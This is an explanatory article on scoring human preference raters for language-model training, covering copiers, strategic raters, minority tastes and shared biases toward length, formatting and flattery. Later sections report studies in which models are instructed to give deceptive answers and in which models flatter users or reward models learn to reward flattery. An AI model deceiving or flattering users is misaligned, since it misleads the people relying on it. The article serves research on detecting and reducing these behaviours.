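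Even if the test succeeds, the score can't distinguish a copier from an honest rater who reads carefully and happens to agree with the model on every pair. It also can't distinguish copying a model from consulting it, which some companies allow. If models become better judges than people, the agreement that remains among people could be mostly shared mistakes, and Zhang, Pang and colleagues warn that their method could then reward errors.

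### Raters who want to tilt the model

Copiers want to save effort, and a well-designed payment can make effort worthwhile. Other raters may care how the trained model behaves, and might want it to favor a political view or recommend a certain product. The theorems about honest equilibria don't cover these raters because they assume that raters care only about their scores.

Payment deters raters who want to sway the result only if lying would lose them more money than the influence is worth to them. Suppose a company pays 10 cents for each match with a careful peer. On a shuffled pair, an honest choice matches 68% of the time and a false one 32%, so each lie costs the rater 3.6 cents on average. A rater with strong political views might accept that loss, and so might one paid by a competitor to lie. The company can pay more per match, but this also puts more pressure on honest raters to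 conform.

How much a rater can gain by lying depends on how the company combines the labels. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study raters who misreport to pull the combined result toward their own preferences, and criticize averaging everyone's feedback equally. Suppose three people rate how detailed a model's answers should be, from 0 to 1. One wants 0.7 and expects the other two to say 0.5. An honest report gives an average of 0.57, but a report of 1 raises it to 0.67, closer to the 0.7 this rater wants. Taking the median would remove the incentive here, since the result is 0.5 either way.

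Raters who only choose between two answers can still use their choice to try to influence the model. A rater who thinks the model is too wordy might pick the shorter answer even when the longer one is better. A graded scale leaves more room to exaggerate, because the same rater could also report "much better" instead of "slightly better".

Hao and Duan propose changing raters' weights over time, and prove that their method makes truthful feedback worthwhile. A rater who doesn't care about the money may still care about future influence. They measure regret, the total loss compared with an ideal way of combining the feedback. If all raters keep equal weights, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average regret per round never shrinks. Regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds under their method, which makes the average after 10,000 rounds about a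 tenth of the average after 100.

Some methods that change weights lack this property. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out that common methods largely assume honest reports. These include Dawid-Skene-style estimates of raters' reliability and lowering a rater's weight after each apparent error. A strategic rater could earn a high weight by rating ordinary pairs honestly, then use it to sway the few pairs they care about. Methods that learn whom to trust also need some standard of accuracy. If that standard is agreement with other raters, an organized group could gain weight by coordinating its members' answers.

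Lies confined to one subject are very hard to detect in an overall score. Suppose 5% of a rater's pairs concern a political issue, and the rater gives a false answer on half of those. The rater's agreement with careful peers falls only from 68% to 67.1%. Detecting that difference with 5% false positives and 5% false negatives would take about 29,000 shared pairs.

If the company looks only at pairs about that issue, the rater's agreement is 50% instead of 68%, and about 80 pairs are enough. But the median rater in Community Alignment would have only three or four such pairs, so the company would usually have to examine groups of raters together. It could also limit how many labels on a sensitive subject come from any one person, and assign those pairs at random so that raters can't seek them out. Neither measure requires the company to decide who is lying. It couldn't tell that from a score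 for each subject, because a rater who sincerely disagrees with most people about the issue would produce the same pattern.

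## Honest raters who differ from the majority

A careful rater with uncommon values or an unusual background can score as low as someone who never reads the answers. Collecting more labels reduces false alarms caused by chance, which can affect any careful rater. But a score that penalizes uncommon tastes keeps flagging the same people, and more data makes it flag them more reliably. If a company then drops their labels, the trained model loses views that were already scarce.

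Differences in taste are widespread. Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. For each of 20 everyday prompts, people picked one of four answers, including some that reflected opposite values and one that struck a balance. One contrast was between traditional and secular values. For example, some people struggling with a loss might want a reply that affirms their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. In every country, people's average choices clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial share leaned clearly toward each end. Only about 14 of each person's 20 choices concerned the values analyzed, so random clicking could account for some of the spread.

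### A worked example with two tastes

Suppose 80% of raters want brevity and 20% want detail. In every pair, one answer is brief and the other detailed, and the company shuffles their order for each rater. All raters read carefully and pick the answer that suits their taste 80% of the time. Two raters with the same taste then agree on 68% of pairs, and two with opposite tastes agree on 32%. A rater who wants detail agrees with randomly chosen peers on

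0.2 × 68% + 0.8 × 32% = 39%

of pairs. The Dasgupta-Ghosh score is this agreement minus the 50% expected on unrelated pairs.

| Rater | Agreement with random peers | Score | Agreement with peers of the same taste | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, wants brevity | 61% | +0.11 | 68% | +0.18 |
| Careful, wants detail | 39% | −0.11 | 68% | +0.18 |
| Random clicker | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

When compared with random peers, the honest rater who wants detail scores lower than someone who reads nothing, and could score +0.11 by reversing every choice. With enough raters per pair, the Dawid-Skene method would treat the brief answer as correct and estimate that raters who want detail are right 20% of the time. It would then count each of their votes for a detailed answer as evidence for the brief one.

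Real disagreements seldom cover every pair. Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues (2020), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*, expect the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule to handle most realistic differences between raters when there are only two labels. But a rule that rewards honesty can still rank honest raters unfairly. Suppose length matters on 30% of pairs, and on the rest everyone picks the better answer 80% of the time. A rater who wants detail agrees with random peers on 59% of pairs, while one who wants brevity, as most raters do, agrees on 66%. The first rater scores better than a random clicker, but the same as a rater who wants brevity and guesses on 41% of pairs. After about 600 shared pairs, a cutoff between the two averages would flag 95% of careful raters who want detail and 5% of careful raters who want brevity.

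The bonus-penalty rule for linked comparisons also assumes that raters are alike. Chen, Feng and Yu give the example of people ranking the features of a phone. Early adopters put cutting-edge technology first, while late adopters want stability, a low price and ease of use. An early adopter whose payment depends on the answers of two late adopters may have a reason to lie.

For example, suppose early adopters rank innovation above performance and performance above price, and late adopters have the reverse order. An early adopter truthfully reports that innovation matters more than price. Both peers are late adopters. One ranks price above performance, and the other ranks performance above innovation. The early adopter loses 2 points for the honest report and would have gained 2 by lying. The same honest report would have earned 2 points if both peers had been early adopters.

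Chen, Feng and Yu expect this problem on polarized subjects such as politics, but the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggests that even everyday prompts can bring out differences in values.

### When the truth serum protects a minority

Prelec proved that the Bayesian truth serum can make honesty the strategy with the highest expected score for minorities too, but whether a minority answer scores well depends on raters' forecasts of how others will answer. Suppose the same two groups always pick the answer they prefer, so 20% of raters pick the detailed answer.

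| Forecasts for the detailed answer | Information score, detailed | Information score, brief |
|---|---|---|
| 35% from raters who want detail, 15% from the others | +0.12 | −0.01 |
| 20% from everyone | 0 | 0 |
| 35% from everyone | −0.56 | +0.21 |

In the first row, the rule works as intended because raters who want detail forecast a higher share for it than the others do. In the second row, everyone already knows that a fifth of raters want detail, perhaps from months of shared work. A rater learns nothing new about other people from preferring a more detailed answer, so neither group raises its forecast and the score gives raters no reason to be honest.

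In the third row, everyone overestimates the size of the minority, perhaps because the company praises thorough answers in its instructions. Raters who want detail then lose points on every pair and score worse than a random clicker, who averages −0.18.

The theorem excludes these cases by assuming that everyone's taste comes from the same kind of random process. *Collective Revelation*, a paper on rewarding honest predictions, compares this to each person tossing a coin to decide whether to prefer red or white wine, with everyone knowing how the results are distributed. Raters from different backgrounds may not share that knowledge, and Agarwal and colleagues knew of no rule in the truth serum's family that handled such differences.

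### A different preference, no preference or a different question

A rater who often disagrees with others may not have unusual preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research to distinguish several things a label can reflect.

| What is behind the label | Example | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine preference | A settled view on whether a model should agree with political statements | Train on it and preserve differences between people |
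| No preference, or a "non-attitude" | The same reply to "Hello" gets 10, 50 and 100 from one rater | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| A preference made up on the spot, or a "constructed preference" | The same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model gets 87 and 54 from one rater | Ask in a better way and interpret the answer cautiously |
| A different reading of the question | One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive | Make the question clearer |

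Low effort, genuine preferences and a different reading of the instructions can all lower a rater's agreement with others. Genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and when the wording changes, so repeating a question can help identify them. But a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will also give stable answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for people who had rated exactly the same response more than once and changed their score by at least 15 points out of 100. They found 44 cases, with an average change of 35 points. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to mistakes such as not reading the response, and one to a genuine but unsettled view.

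These counts don't show how common each kind is, because the researchers examined only cases where the score had changed. They also judged whether a preference was plausible partly from the content, and classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar messages as non-attitudes. Someone who gives the same greeting 10 and then 100 may be clicking carelessly. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but people who skim can also pass these checks.

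Ghafouri and colleagues' second test used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harm of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The dataset deliberately includes many borderline prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words. People's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. However, the average ratings of those two requests also differed by 15 points, so raters may have seen a difference that the researchers did not.

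In four other pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. In 7.9% of cases, people rated the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher. The researchers interpret this as a sign of non-attitudes, but acknowledge that it could reflect unusual values. A filter based on their ordering could therefore remove honest raters with unusual values.

### Removing noise or removing lenient raters

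The paper's main result uses a different measure of inconsistency. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

inconsistency = variance of ratings within the theme / variance in random sets of that person's ratings

A ratio of 0 means the person gave every prompt on the theme the same rating. A ratio of 1 means their ratings varied as much within the theme as in a random selection of prompts.

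People's average ratios formed a continuum, with no separate group of bad raters, and most were below 1. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in these ratios, but the ratios were closely related to how harmful people judged the prompts to be. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did, and inconsistency correlated with harm ratings at −0.65.

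The paper says that filtering out the inconsistent raters moves mean ratings by about 13 points and flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix supports smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the mean ratings of the consistent and inconsistent halves of the raters, so dropping the inconsistent half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. In simulated panels of five raters, the majority label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when the panels came only from the consistent half, and for 11 (7%) when they came only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two percentages. The researchers don't report how many labels would flip if they dropped half the raters at random, which could also change some borderline labels.

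One possible explanation is that the filter removes noise. Random ratings on this scale average 50, so guessing lowers the mean rating of anyone whose careful ratings would average above 50. Inconsistent raters could therefore seem lenient even if their views are not. Ghafouri and colleagues favor a version of this explanation, that treating all raters alike gives unstable judgments too much weight.

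The filter may instead be changing whose views count. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 20 has a ratio of 0, while one who separates mild from serious requests within each theme can have a ratio near 1, as can a random clicker. If raters who make such distinctions also find more requests harmless, the filter removes careful, lenient raters and makes the majority stricter.

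Some of the disagreement in PluriHarms seems genuine. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Safety models also predicted ratings better when the researchers adapted them to individual raters, which wouldn't work if the differences between people were only noise. But adapting a model to a rater would also improve its predictions if that rater just had a habit of using the top of the scale.

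Both readings could be partly right, and the existing ratings aren't enough to tell how much each contributes. Having raters score the same prompts again would help separate them, because a lenient person with settled views should give more consistent ratings than a guesser. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

### Scoring raters within groups

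In the example with two tastes, an honest rater who wants detail has an agreement rate of 39%, which rises to 68% when raters are compared with peers from their own group. But such peers are harder to find for smaller groups. With four raters per comparison, as in MultiPref, someone from a group that makes up 20% of raters has only a 49% chance of being matched with at least one other member.

The company also has to know which raters have similar tastes, and background is a poor guide to that. In PluriHarms, personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings on their own and 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits, although most of the variation came from the prompts. In the sushi data, Chen, Feng and Yu found average payments of 0.105 to 0.175 within six groups defined by sex, age and region, compared with 0.138 when they drew peers from all 5,000 people. Matching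 by background therefore gave no consistent improvement, although some groups had fewer than 50 members.

Grouping raters by their ratings avoids penalizing honest raters for differing from the majority, but it can also hide low-effort or dishonest ones. Raters who always pick the longer response, or who copy the same chatbot, would look like a group with a strong shared taste and score very well when compared with each other.

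### Learning how different raters' answers relate

Agarwal and colleagues adapt correlated agreement to populations whose raters differ from one another. They cite a proof that, for such a population, no rule using only the raters' answers can make honesty the strictly best strategy unless the distribution of the raters' signals is known. Their method estimates these distributions from answers to many items. It clusters raters by their patterns of error, similar to those Dawid and Skene estimate for individuals, and estimates which labels tend to occur together for each pair of clusters.

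In the paper's example of students grading essays, one cluster grades accurately, an "extremal" cluster uses only A and E, and a "contrarian" cluster swaps good and bad grades. The method might count an A from an extremal grader as agreeing with a B from an accurate grader or an E from a contrarian.

In the example with two tastes, the method would learn that raters who want detail and raters who want brevity usually make opposite choices, and would reward them for disagreeing. The two groups disagree on 68% of shared pairs and 50% of unrelated ones, so an honest rater who wants detail earns +0.18 against a peer from either group.

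Clustering reduces the amount of data needed. With 1,000 raters, a company would otherwise have to estimate relationships for about 500,000 pairs of raters, but three clusters require only six tables, including one for each cluster with itself. But clustering makes the guarantee of honesty approximate, because raters within a cluster aren't identical and the estimated tables contain errors. Collecting more labels reduces only the errors in the tables. In eight crowdsourcing datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found that the error from clustering was small even with few clusters.

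A rater who deliberately reverses every choice can also join the contrarian cluster and earn the same score as an honest rater.

### Asking again and asking more clearly

Repeated items can be used to check a rater's consistency without any information about groups. A rater who agrees with few people but answers repeated items consistently is probably not guessing, though they could be following a fixed rule.

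Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, and at least 15 to 20 items per rater, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, 500 repeated labels add $250 to a $5,000 project. For the median Community Alignment rater, 15 to 20 repeats would add 22% to 30% more work. Even 20 repeats give only a rough check. At the match rates used earlier (90% for careful raters and 70% for raters who guess half the time), flagging anyone with five or more mismatches catches 76% of the raters who guess half the time but also flags 4% of careful raters.

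Careful people can also fail this check if they have no settled preference and make one up each time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest offering an "unsure" option and not penalizing people for using it. A company that scores raters by plain agreement would have to exclude "unsure" answers from the score, since raters could otherwise match each other by always choosing it.

Testing whether wording affects the answers costs more, because someone has to write versions that differ only in wording. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a program with both repeats and rewording costs an extra 15% to 25%. Finding raters who understand the question differently requires comparing groups and interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they reach their judgments. The researchers estimate that a full program of this kind roughly doubles the cost of labeling. A cheaper first step is to replace a broad question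 about helpfulness with separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity, which raters are less likely to interpret differently.

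## When raters agree because they share a bias

Scoring raters by how well they agree with each other can penalize honest people with unusual tastes and reward people who make the same mistake. If most raters choose whichever answer sounds more confident, they agree with one another even when that answer is wrong, and the few who notice the error look unreliable.

The argument that a high score doesn't show accuracy has three premises:

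1. The scores measure dependence between reports, meaning how much one rater's choices reveal about another's.
2. Anything that raters notice in common can make their reports dependent.
3. All raters notice how long, fluent, confident and flattering an answer is, even if they don't check whether it is correct.

If all three are true, a high score could come from shared attention to quality or from shared attention to something else.

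Plain agreement, correlated agreement and mutual information all measure dependence between raters' answers, and so does the Bayesian truth serum, though less obviously. Mytsyk and colleagues restate Prelec's result that, in a very large group of honest raters, a rater's average information score equals the information that the rater's answer carries about the true split of opinion, beyond what another rater's answer already reveals. A bias that everyone predicts exactly adds nothing to the score, because the answers it favors are then no more common than predicted. Expert checks and gold questions can expose a shared bias because they bring in information from outside the group, unless the experts have the same bias.

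A feature that raters all notice raises their agreement only if it differs between the two answers and they respond to it in the same direction. If half the raters prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, a rater who judges by length agrees with a random peer no more often than one who flips a coin.

### An example with length

Suppose careful raters judge quality correctly on 70% of pairs and make mistakes independently. Other raters always choose the longer answer, and length is unrelated to quality. Two careful raters agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs. Two raters who go by length agree on every pair, and a careful rater and a rater who goes by length agree on 50%.

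If a share s of raters go by length, the average agreement with a random peer is

careful rater: 0.58(1 − s) + 0.5s

rater who goes by length: 0.5(1 − s) + s

The two are equal when s = 0.08/0.58, or about 14%.

| Share of raters who go by length | Agreement of a careful rater | Agreement of a rater who goes by length |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57.6% | 52.5% |
| 14% | 56.9% | 57.0% |
| 30% | 55.6% | 65.0% |
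| 50% | 54.0% | 75.0% |

Raters who judge by length are right on only half the pairs, but once they make up more than about 14% of raters, they agree with their peers more often than careful raters do. Subtracting the agreement between raters' answers to unrelated pairs doesn't correct this, because that agreement is 50% for everyone.

The harder the pairs, the fewer raters with a common shortcut it takes to reach the tipping point. The tipping point rises to 39% if careful raters are right 90% of the time, and falls below 4% if they are right 60% of the time.

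This can happen even if no rater ignores quality completely. Suppose instead that every rater judges quality on 70% of pairs, with the same accuracy as before, and chooses by length on the other 30%.

| Rater | Correct choices | Agreement with typical peers |
|---|---|---|
| Always judges quality | 70% | 55.6% |
| Typical | 64% | 58.4% |
| Always goes by length | 50% | 65.0% |

Here the ranking by agreement is the exact reverse of the ranking by accuracy. The threshold is again about 14%. If typical raters judge by length on more pairs than that, a rater gains by doing so even more often.

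### How far labels favor length, style and flattery

By 2024, researchers had linked preference labels to answer length and to agreement with the user's opinions. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured a wider range of features in *What's In My Human Feedback?* They used a neural network to find how paired answers typically differ, then estimated how each difference related to people's choices. They studied seven datasets and left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding.

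The table shows some of the results. LMArena collects votes from visitors to a public website, and HH-RLHF is a 2022 Anthropic dataset. Each figure is the difference in win rate between answers with and without the feature, with answer length held constant.

| Feature of the answer | Dataset | Difference in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold text | LMArena | +19 points |
| Paragraphs instead of bullet points | Community Alignment | −48 points |
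| Optimism without criticism | Community Alignment | +12 points |
| Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | HH-RLHF | −14 points |
| A definitive, unqualified answer | Reddit | +8 points |
| Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | PRISM | −8 points |

A gap of 19 points means that the formatted answer wins about 59.5% of the time if the two are otherwise evenly matched. Raters would produce the same figure if they went by formatting on 19% of those pairs and judged quality on the rest. A 19% share is already past the tipping point if formatting has nothing to do with quality and careful judgments are right 70% of the time.

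However, the study shows only that these features correlate with people's choices. A well-formatted answer may win because it is also better organized. Movva and colleagues give no figure for length because they held it constant to study the other features.

The same trait often helps an answer in one dataset and hurts it in another. Flippant jokes help on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF, and Reddit users like a critical stance that Community Alignment raters dislike. No single list of biases would therefore fit every dataset. But peer scores compare people who work on the same task under the same instructions, so a bias can affect the scores even if it is common only among those people.

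Raters' preferences also differ within a dataset. In Community Alignment, the strongest disagreement was over formatting, with an estimated 18% of raters preferring paragraphs to lists. Such disagreement weakens the effect of a shared feature but doesn't remove it. If the raters who go by formatting split 82 to 18 in favor of lists, those who choose lists overtake careful raters once formatting raters make up 20% of the total, compared with 14% if they all choose lists.

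*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs used to train a popular family of reward models. The labels favored the answer with a list or similar structure 65.5% of the time when only one answer had it, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it.

The same researchers then ran a more controlled test, which gave different results for people. They used a language model to make answers longer, more structured, vaguer, more flattering or more jargon-heavy, while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (correlation −0.12), and they chose the flattering answer only about half the time. Reward models favored the features (correlation +0.36), and language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to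 85% of the time.

Structure was an exception. Reward models nearly always chose the structured version and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs, so the majority must usually have preferred it too.

The test may understate how much flattery sways raters, because some of the rewritten answers were crude. One told the user that it was "truly amazing how perfectly exercise aligns with optimal health outcomes". Raters may dislike flattery this obvious and still favor an answer that subtly accepts their opinion. But the results are evidence against assuming that all raters favor every such feature. The evidence for a shared bias is strong for formatting and weaker for jargon and flattery.

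People also often prefer the shorter, less formatted answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test for reward models from LMArena votes in which the person rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted.

### Taking a known bias out of the score

A company that suspects raters favor longer answers can adjust for this as it would for a language model's labels, by grouping the pairs according to which answer is longer. Raters who always choose the longer answer then score 0, while careful raters still score 0.08 points for each pair they share with a careful peer.

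The adjustment works only for a bias that the company knows about and can measure. Suppose two raters pick whichever answer sounds more confident, and that answer is the longer one in 70% of pairs. Adjusting for length lowers their score from 0.50 to 0.42, which is still more than five times the score of two careful raters. The company could also measure tone, but only if it thought to do so.

Adjusting for length also removes agreement that comes from a real preference. Suppose the longer answer is better on 80% of pairs because users need the detail. The score for two careful raters then falls from 0.08 to 0.05, so distinguishing them from guessers takes more than twice as many pairs. Someone who always picks the longer answer gives better labels than the careful raters, at 80% correct against 70%, but still scores 0. That score is reasonable if the company wants information it couldn't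 get from a word count, but it doesn't mean the labels are bad.

Researchers who correct reward models face the same difficulty. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and hurt performance. It aims to stop length from affecting the score only when correctness stays the same. The paper tests this on mathematics problems, where a correct solution can be short or long. Nobody can hold correctness fixed in this way on a question such as which necklace to give as a present.

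### Answers that are more popular than predicted

Raters' predictions of how others will answer can sometimes reveal that the majority is wrong, even if nobody has identified the bias responsible. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict. This "surprisingly popular" method makes the same comparison as the truth serum's information score, but uses it to choose an answer instead of scoring people.

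The best-known example of the "surprisingly popular" method asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. According to figures from McCoy reported by RetailWire, only a third of a group of MIT students correctly answered no, but the students had predicted that only 23% would. "No" was therefore the surprisingly popular answer, even though most of the students answered yes.

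The method works here because people who think Philadelphia is the capital expect few others to disagree, while people who know it is Harrisburg also know that many others don't. If the first group forecast 15% for "no" and the second forecast 39%, the average across all respondents would be the observed 23%.

According to MIT News, the method made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident on average. Prelec and colleagues prove that it finds the best answer under certain assumptions about voters, and that choosing by majority or by confidence can fail under the same assumptions. The method works on a single question, so a company could apply it to one preference pair if enough raters judged the pair and predicted how others would judge it.

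The method can overturn a wrong majority only if some people know the right answer and expect the others to get it wrong. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* says that people in a correct minority often expect this. For example, someone who has learned that Los Angeles is east of Reno, Nevada, probably remembers being surprised, and so expects others to get it wrong.

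Suppose raters compare a fluent answer that contains an error with a plain, correct answer, and 20% choose the plain one. The table shows forecasts of that share.

| Situation | Forecast by those who choose the plain answer | Forecast by the others | Average forecast | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some raters spot the error and expect most people to miss it | 25% | 5% | 9% | Plain |
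| Some raters spot the error and think it is obvious | 70% | 10% | 22% | Fluent |
| Nobody spots the error, and some raters just like plain writing | 25% | 25% | 25% | Fluent |

If the raters who spot the error think others will spot it too, they raise the average forecast so much that their answer looks unpopular by comparison. If nobody spots the error, the result depends only on how well people predict each other's taste in writing. The plain answer would win by luck if everyone forecast 15%.

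A well-known bias is easier to correct than a hidden one. Experienced raters may know that others favor long answers and account for this when they forecast others' ratings. If no rater has the expertise to spot an error, forecasts can't reveal it.

### Crowds of language models

Researchers can easily test these methods on questions with known answers by collecting thousands of votes and forecasts from language models. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models yes-or-no questions, sampling each model 25 times. The questions covered common sense, general facts, expert knowledge and events after the models' training data ended. The models also predicted how the votes would split.

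No method for combining the votes, including majority voting and the surprisingly popular method, was consistently more accurate than a single response. On the expert questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. That set was small, but the models clearly tended to give the same wrong answers. They were also better at predicting other models' answers than at identifying the correct ones, so the knowledgeable minority that the surprisingly popular method relies on was usually missing.

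The researchers then showed the models strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, but some pairs of models still made correlated choices, with correlations as high as 0.35. A peer score would have counted this as evidence that the choices reflected something real.

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested the method on 871 code review items and four language models. Every version of the truth serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, though the truth serum gave better estimates of how likely each answer was to be right. Liu blames the models' shared training data for the lower accuracy.

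Agreement can work well when models make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement across different models to choose among 12 solutions to the same problem. Among the tested methods that did not use the correct answers, this was the most accurate on every benchmark with room to improve. The paper attributes this result to errors that the models did not share, and it could use the remaining shared errors to predict how often agreement would fail.

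These results don't carry over directly to people, who have more varied experience than models trained on much the same text. But raters who follow the same instructions, read the same two answers and perhaps consult the same chatbot are less independent than a random crowd.

### Peer prediction as a test of models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 conference by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, tests whether peer prediction can identify good answers from language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first on its own and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is

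ln P(first answer | second answer) − ln P(first answer)

If reading the second answer raises the estimate from 10% to 20%, its writer gets ln 2 = 0.69 points. The idea is that a good answer helps predict what others will write, including the mistakes of weaker participants. The researchers used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, all with known answers, but withheld those answers from the scoring method.

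In the training experiment, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers lowered its accuracy. Training it further on 120,000 pairs of answers, to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score in each pair, recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

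The four participants who supplied answers for this training were copies of the same model, and only one was instructed to deceive. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one of four participants was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were and honest participants no longer had a majority. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher with two deceptive participants, and results were mixed with three. The good results from small experts surprised the researchers, who explain them by saying that an expert that can't work out the answer alone depends more on what the participants write.

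If most participants sincerely believe the same falsehood, their answers help to predict each other just as the deceptive models' answers did, even though these participants aren't knowingly giving wrong answers.

Peer prediction scores also tracked correctness unevenly. The researchers compared average scores with average accuracy by subject:

| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
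|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

In general knowledge, higher scores went with lower accuracy. Popular misconceptions are one possible reason, but the paper doesn't test this. It suggests instead that models share more of their background beliefs about science and mathematics, so those subjects would fit the theory's assumptions better.

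For individual answers, the correlation with correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, −0.04 with 3 billion and −0.16 with 7 billion. The researchers point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be small, which explains the size of these numbers but not why two are negative. They recommend choosing the best expert by trying several on questions with known answers, but a company that did this would need some ground truth.

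### A truth serum against flattery

Mytsyk and colleagues use the truth serum to stop a language model from changing its answers to match the user's opinion. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions and added a user's opinion to each. During training, the model answered each question 64 times and predicted how people would answer. They used each response's truth serum score as its reward, so they didn't need to know the correct answers to train the model.

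To measure flattery, the researchers asked the model 100 test questions, each with and without the user's opinion. The opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of questions before training and 4% after. Accuracy on the questions that included an opinion rose from 80% to 93%.

Accuracy without the user's opinion was two points lower after training, so this result doesn't show that the truth serum found the truth. The model could already answer most of the questions correctly but didn't always report those answers. Training moved its reports closer to the answers it gives without the user's opinion.

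The effect was also less general than the main result suggests. On the same test, three of the four other models the researchers trained showed little or no change. All five models held their positions longer when a user kept pushing back, but the improvement was statistically significant for only three. The researchers ran each experiment once. A supervised method that trained on the correct answers did slightly better with about one eightieth of the computation.

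Some of the results don't fit the theory. Rewarding only the forecasts reduced flattery almost as much as the full score did, even though that part of the score doesn't depend on the model's answer. Rewarding only the information score failed completely, and the model gave the same answer to nearly everything. A model like that never changes its answer under pressure, so the researchers had to check accuracy to detect the failure.

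### Honest reports and correct ones

Defenders of these scoring rules reply that shared bias is not a failure of the rules, because the rules are meant to elicit honest reports, whether or not those reports are correct. Prelec designed the truth serum for subjective questions, where the goal is to learn a person's own opinion. Mytsyk and colleagues write that their results provide no evidence about correctness and that the same reward would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs.

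The reply is right about the theorems. A rater who prefers a flattering answer and says so is being honest, so a rule that rewards honesty should reward that rater. When the instructions ask for personal taste, as they do in Community Alignment, a widely shared preference for optimistic answers or bulleted lists is simply a finding about people.

But the reply doesn't help a company that uses the scores to judge its raters' work. If the company asked for the more accurate answer, it can't treat a high score as evidence that a rater checked the facts. The reply also doesn't cover raters who choose by length to save time. They could have made the judgment the company wanted, but they get high scores without making it.

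When honest raters share a bias, whoever trains the model has to deal with it. A label records which answer a rater preferred but not why, so a reward model may learn the wrong reason. In the controlled test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models favored superficial features far more than people did. The researchers then added training pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature loses, but this reduced the models' disagreement with the human majority only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

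Developers can also correct the labels themselves. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena voters strongly disliked refusals, often choosing an answer with unsafe content over one that declined a harmful request. The researchers reversed the labels on 1,000 such pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), with no clear loss on other tests. Peer scores couldn't have found these labels because the voters agreed with one another, so the researchers had to decide for themselves that the majority was wrong.

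Another option is to limit what the reward model can learn. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) trains reward models that score answers on a list of named behaviors. One of them learned from an AI labeler's choices to reward flattery, although the labeler's written principles discouraged it. The paper's remedy is to prevent the reward model from rewarding behaviors listed as undesirable, which again requires somebody to write the list.

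Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty left its confidence and accuracy unchanged. The researchers also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found too little reported evidence to show that any of them had removed one bias without creating or worsening another. They recommend tracking length, confidence and flattery in the trained model's answers, and checking some of those answers for correctness.
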